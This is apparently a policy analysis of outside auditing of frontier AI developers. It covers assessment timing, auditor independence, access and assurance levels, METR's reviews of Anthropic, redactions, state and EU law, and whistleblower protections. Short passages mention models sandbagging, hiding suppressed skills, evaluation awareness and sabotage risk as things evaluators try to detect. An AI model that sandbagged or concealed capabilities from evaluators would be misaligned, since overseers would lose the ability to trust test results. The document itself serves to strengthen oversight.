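Assessments on fixed dates would take the choice of timing away from developers. In 2025, METR planned to assess each company as a whole periodically, covering its most advanced models, and to combine the results into a public account of the industry. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) recommends continuous assessment by evaluators who work inside the company and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

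A fixed assessment calendar covers models that the developer never releases, and the developer cannot avoid assessment by calling a new model an update. But the developer can plan around the dates. If assessments are quarterly, a model put into use the day after one will not be assessed for three months, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

Unannounced visits make that kind of planning useless. If an assessor visits four times a year on average, at completely random times, the chance of a visit in any given month is

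$$1 - e^{-1/3} \approx 28\%.$$

The developer faces this chance whenever it launches the model. But random visits can leave long gaps, since about one interval in seven would exceed six months. Combining fixed quarterly dates with a few surprise visits would limit the gaps and still leave no safe day for a launch.

Even with assessments on fixed dates, assessors would still have to examine a major new model before the public or the company's own researchers could use it widely. Otherwise, assessors conducting an annual audit might discover in December that a model released in March was dangerous.

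### The cost of waiting

Every day of testing between the end of training and release delays the product. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $10 million a day. A test of 20 business days takes four weeks and costs the developer $280 million, so the developer has a strong reason to offer an early checkpoint or a three-day window. If the assessor does most of its work during training and needs only three days for the final version, the cost falls to $30 million. Apollo makes the same argument for its checkpoint tests, which run alongside training and should not delay the release.

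A month's delay also hurts customers, because a model that can break into computer systems can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, which stay open longer without it. This is an argument for giving trusted defenders early access, but early access is itself a kind of release and needs its own test.

Waiting can also bring benefits that a count of lost sales leaves out. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Lifland's group estimated that the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. A pause can therefore be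 valuable even if it barely slows the technology, provided that the company uses the time for safety work.

Competition makes it hard for a single company to sustain a long wait. The Straits Times read the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. A legal minimum would impose the same delay on every developer it covered, so none of them would lose customers to another by testing properly. Developers in countries without such a rule would still have an advantage, which would grow with the length of the required wait.

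## Who checks, what they may see and what follows

A minimum token budget does nothing unless somebody confirms that the developer used it. Sealed tasks, checkpoint logs, signed statements about training, and retests after a fingerprint changes also need a checker. Someone outside the company has to read the failed runs, compare the file on the test servers with the log, and check whether the final report follows the registered plan.

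The developer with the 20 hacking tasks now has an assessor to do this work. But the developer may have picked the assessor and may be paying them. It also decides what the assessor can see, and may have the right to cut parts of the findings before anyone else reads them. If the result is still bad, the developer can often release the model anyway.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

Suppose the hacking model is a borderline case that a careful assessor would clear 30% of the time. If the developer can sound out four assessors before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them would clear the model is

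$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 76\%.$$

All four assessors in this example are honest. The real gain would be smaller because they would see much the same evidence, but the developer still benefits from picking among their opinions, as it did from picking among checkpoints.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with more than 40 contributors, recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. It would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between developer and auditing jobs. Some contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though these rules would mostly restrict auditors.

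The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants picked and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Rechecking a smokestack reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about what an AI model could do with a better harness.

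AI developers still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for them, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as current evaluators. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner for its survival, but a disclosure rule should cover this kind of relationship.

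METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company's research in autumn 2026, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR still depends on companies for access, however, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. One member of its team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

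So far this dependence has not stopped METR from criticising developers. In May 2026 METR judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. That is encouraging, but a company could still punish a critic by letting the next agreement lapse, and outsiders might never learn why.

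### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To define it, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access: they send the model questions and read its answers. AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds some of the model's internals. These can include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word and make scores less noisy. AL3, or "white-box" access, gives evaluators full access to the model and lets them fine-tune it. The table adds an inference about which kinds of gaming each level could expose.

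| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Gaming it could expose | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, sometimes reasoning traces | Minimal | A weak harness; a gap between registered and held-out tasks | The training data; other checkpoints that scored higher |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | Unfavourable internal results that the developer left out; some unspoken evaluation awareness | Skills that only further training would bring back |
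| AL3 | All internals, plus fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Suppressed skills; most sandbagging; training on the registered tasks | Records that the developer falsified or never handed over |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. By that last criterion, every test in a pre-committed regime calls for AL3, because what happens next depends on whether the result crosses the registered threshold. A developer could try to avoid AL3 by describing its model as a minor update, so the assessor should set the access level, or at least have the right to contest it.

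Fine-tuning access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator that learns to get around a model's safeguards could leak the method, and one that works for several companies could accidentally carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with activity logs, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that don't expose the model file. Other industries already use all of these measures in some form.

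### How far to take the company's word

An assessor with AL3 access can examine one checkpoint in great detail and still have only the developer's word that it is the version customers will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses that problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
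- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers the company as a whole. The proposal sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

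In the hacking example, an AAL-1 audit could find that the harness was poor or that the model did much worse on the registered tasks than on new ones. In an AAL-2 audit, auditors would see governance records and interview staff, so they might also discover that managers had loosened the threshold after an early result, or that engineers had used the model for months before anyone tested it. They might well miss a second training branch that the company had deliberately left out of its checkpoint log, which no audit available today is guaranteed to catch.

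Under the proposal, each finding would also list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. An assessor could, for example, clear the hacking model only for the tested fingerprint, with its current tools and token limits. The clearance would then expire when the developer added a better harness, without anybody having to prove that the new combination was dangerous.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

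METR's autumn study is the best public example of deep access so far. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and they held about 15 interviews. According to the METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw internal metrics on training, computing power in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models still had limits.

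Deep access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and base its estimate that the pace of progress had doubled partly on models that no outsider could have tested. But Anthropic kept control of two things that matter for gaming.

The first was the scope of the study. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Companies can have ordinary reasons for this, and nothing in the public record suggests a bad one. Still, an assessor checking for a hidden branch of training would need this kind of data, and a developer with something to hide could use the same right to withdraw.

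Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published study without METR's consent. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, wished for fewer redactions, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

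METR was estimating the pace of research, not checking a registered plan, and nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead it. The study is therefore good evidence of what terms a leading developer will accept, but it doesn't show how often an assessor working under those terms would catch a cheating developer.

### What a determined developer could have done in 2025

In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said when announcing the review that it had had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

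METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assurance checklist that asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability and that the model had not sandbagged at any point in training. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

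The questions were still useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Follow-up questions can uncover an honest mistake like this one because the company wants the right answer, but a company that already knew its answer was false would have no reason to look again.

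More interviews would help against such a company. Suppose that one employee in ten knows an answer is false and would say so if asked. One randomly chosen interview would expose the false answer 10% of the time, and 15 would expose it

$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%$$

of the time. By this measure, the 2026 study was much harder to game than the 2025 review. The estimate is generous, because volunteers are not a random sample and employees may protect their employer. If only three people in a company of thousands know the truth, even 15 interviews will almost certainly miss them.

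### What a developer may black out

Developers have good reasons to redact evaluations, which can contain instructions that would help a terrorist or training methods that were expensive to develop. Anthropic said that its redactions in November 2026 were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a commercial reason and arguably a safety reason too. But a developer could also use a right to redact evidence to hide an embarrassing result, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot tell why the text was removed.

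The amount companies have redacted varies widely. In 2025, Anthropic made relatively small cuts to its sabotage report and marked each one where it occurred. It let METR read the full text and comment publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable, and METR thought they were. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The much heavier redactions that autumn may reflect the subject, since the pace of a company's research is closer to its trade secrets than its safety procedures are.

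Terms also vary between projects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely, though it made no redactions. METR's two November publications describe only a right to redact, with METR free to reveal that Anthropic had used it and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions.

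METR's right to disclose redactions is worth copying, because a company with a veto can hide that it has redacted anything. For the hacking test, a regulator could let the developer redact the tasks and the details of its harness, but never the score, the verdict, a deviation from the plan or the number of redactions. The assessor could send the regulator an unredacted copy. That would protect most legitimate secrets while letting someone other than the assessor check the reasoning.

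Cotra (2026), writing personally and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. If experts must rely on private judgement, the field cannot work out what good evidence looks like. Registration helps with part of this problem. An auditor can already check a claim such as "The model solved fewer than ten of these 20 tasks, with this harness and budget", even if people still disagree about what it implies for safety.

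### What happens after a bad result

An assessor can do everything right and have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down:

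| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of the 211, findings with some documented uptake in policy | 40 |
| Of those 40, cases that involved binding action | 1 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, findings without a specific and proportionate documented response from the company | 154 |

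The last row means that companies publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 most serious findings, or 14%. To count, a company had to describe a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connect it to the finding. Companies that quietly fixed a problem therefore appear in the same row as companies that ignored it. The true response rate is probably higher, perhaps much higher, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, which is a problem if the public is supposed to rely on these evaluations.

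Casper also contributed to the access levels and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so these are not three independent sources in favour of stronger outside checks. But the Belfer counts are based on published reports that others can examine.

A registered plan can remove some of the doubt by fixing the response in advance. The hacking plan could say that a score of ten or more requires named safeguards before release, and that the assessor must then attack those safeguards and publish the result. It could also give the developer two weeks to contest the score by requesting a larger test, with the safeguards in place meanwhile. Without terms like these, a developer could meet a requirement to "add safeguards" by making a small change to a filter months later, with nobody checking it.

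### Legal duties and their price

The law now supports some of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of frontier models. In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the code of practice describes one way to meet them. The New York column gives the terms on which Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
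|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Testing | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when releasing a new frontier model | Publish information about safety protocols | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them |
| Outside assessment | Disclose how far outsiders took part | No compulsory audit | Under the code, use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
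| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Allows fines for false statements | Allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

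None of these laws requires a developer to register a plan. The European code comes closest to requiring an independent assessor, but a developer can go without an assessor if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early but finds no one qualified. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Illinois is stricter on this point because it requires an annual outside audit of compliance.

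Bans on false statements make registration more useful. If a developer registers a 50-million-token budget, uses 5 million and reports 50 million, it has made a specific statement that a prosecutor can prove false. The bans do little about weak plans, because a developer that registers 5 million tokens and uses 5 million has told the truth. SB 53 also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would cover most disputes about judgement.

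Whether a fine deters depends on its size $F$, the probability $q$ that someone detects and proves the violation, and the developer's gain $G$. A developer that cares only about money complies when

$$qF > G.$$

Suppose that skipping four weeks of proper testing is worth $280 million to a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum would be $600 million, which would deter the developer if the chance of detection were above 47%. Companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and angry staff, so even small fines have some effect. But for a large developer, SB 53 probably deters mainly through the publicity of an enforcement case. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but negotiations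 with the governor reduced them.

### Proposals for a stronger system

National rules in the United States were still mostly voluntary or proposed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a White House agreement from September 2026 that committed six AI companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord may still have had an effect, since Anthropic cited the pledge on outside evaluators when announcing METR's new access two weeks later.

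The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. A developer that broke this rule would owe at least $1 million a day. In the example above, the minimum fine for four weeks of violation would be $28 million, far below the gain, but the government could set a higher fine.

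*Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes a private industry of auditors under a nonprofit standards body. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without the need for government approval, an industry body might adopt only the standards that its members already meet.

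### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Compulsory audits would take away the developer's strongest leverage, the ability to withdraw. An assessor could insist on the dropped compute check or on seeing the latest checkpoint without worrying about losing access. Like a legal waiting period, a mandate would bind careful and careless companies alike, and it would make submitting a false checkpoint log riskier.

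Cost is a weak objection to assessing the largest developers. If every assessment took as much work as METR's at Anthropic, quarterly assessments of five companies would need about 550 person-weeks a year, or some 12 full-time people. METR looked at only a few questions, and a full audit might take ten times as much work, but 120 people would still be few compared with the companies' staff. It is harder to find people with the right skills who do not already work for a developer and will not take a job with one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

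Security is a more serious worry because each new assessor gives attackers another place to look for secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents at METR from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. On-site access with company equipment reduces this risk, but it lets the developer watch the assessors work.

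Auditing can also become a formality. If a law requires an audit before the methods are ready, auditors may only tick boxes, and a developer could then cite a clean audit as proof of safety. Cotra's argument supports this concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the danger and lists avoiding a checkbox exercise among its most urgent challenges.

A sensible mandate would therefore start with questions of fact. Even without a settled science of AI risk, auditors can already check whether the developer used the registered harness, whether the tested model's fingerprint matches the released model's, and whether the log accounts for the company's computing power. Broader judgements, such as whether a threshold is in the right place, could stay advisory until different auditors tend to reach the same answer from the same evidence. Plan review would still have to catch most weak plans and loose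 thresholds, but hidden deviations would be much harder to get away with.

### Employees as a check

Some deviations leave no trace in the records an assessor sees, but an engineer may know that the team ran the registered tasks 30 times before the official test, or that somebody trained the model to fail them. Suppose ten employees know, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, that chance rises to 80%. If only two people know, the same protection raises it from 10% to 28%, so whistleblowing works best against schemes that involve many people.

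SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and may not use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give regular updates to anyone who uses it. These protections leave out many people who might notice a deviation, such as a programmer on the product team. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover AI workers more broadly.

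Breaking a registered plan is not in itself illegal under SB 53, so an employee who reports it might not qualify for protection. A developer could fix this by including the plan in its published framework. An undisclosed departure from the plan would then violate the law, and covered employees could safely report it. A developer that wanted to remain free to depart from its plan would have no reason to do this, so a regulator could require it.

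Employees can report a false statement only if they know that the company has made it. When METR sent Anthropic the checklist in 2025, it asked the company to let employees read the answers. Companies could also let employees read the registered plan, the checkpoint log and the final report, each printed with an address at the regulator. This would cost almost nothing, and a manager tempted to sign a false answer would know that the engineers who ran the test would read it.
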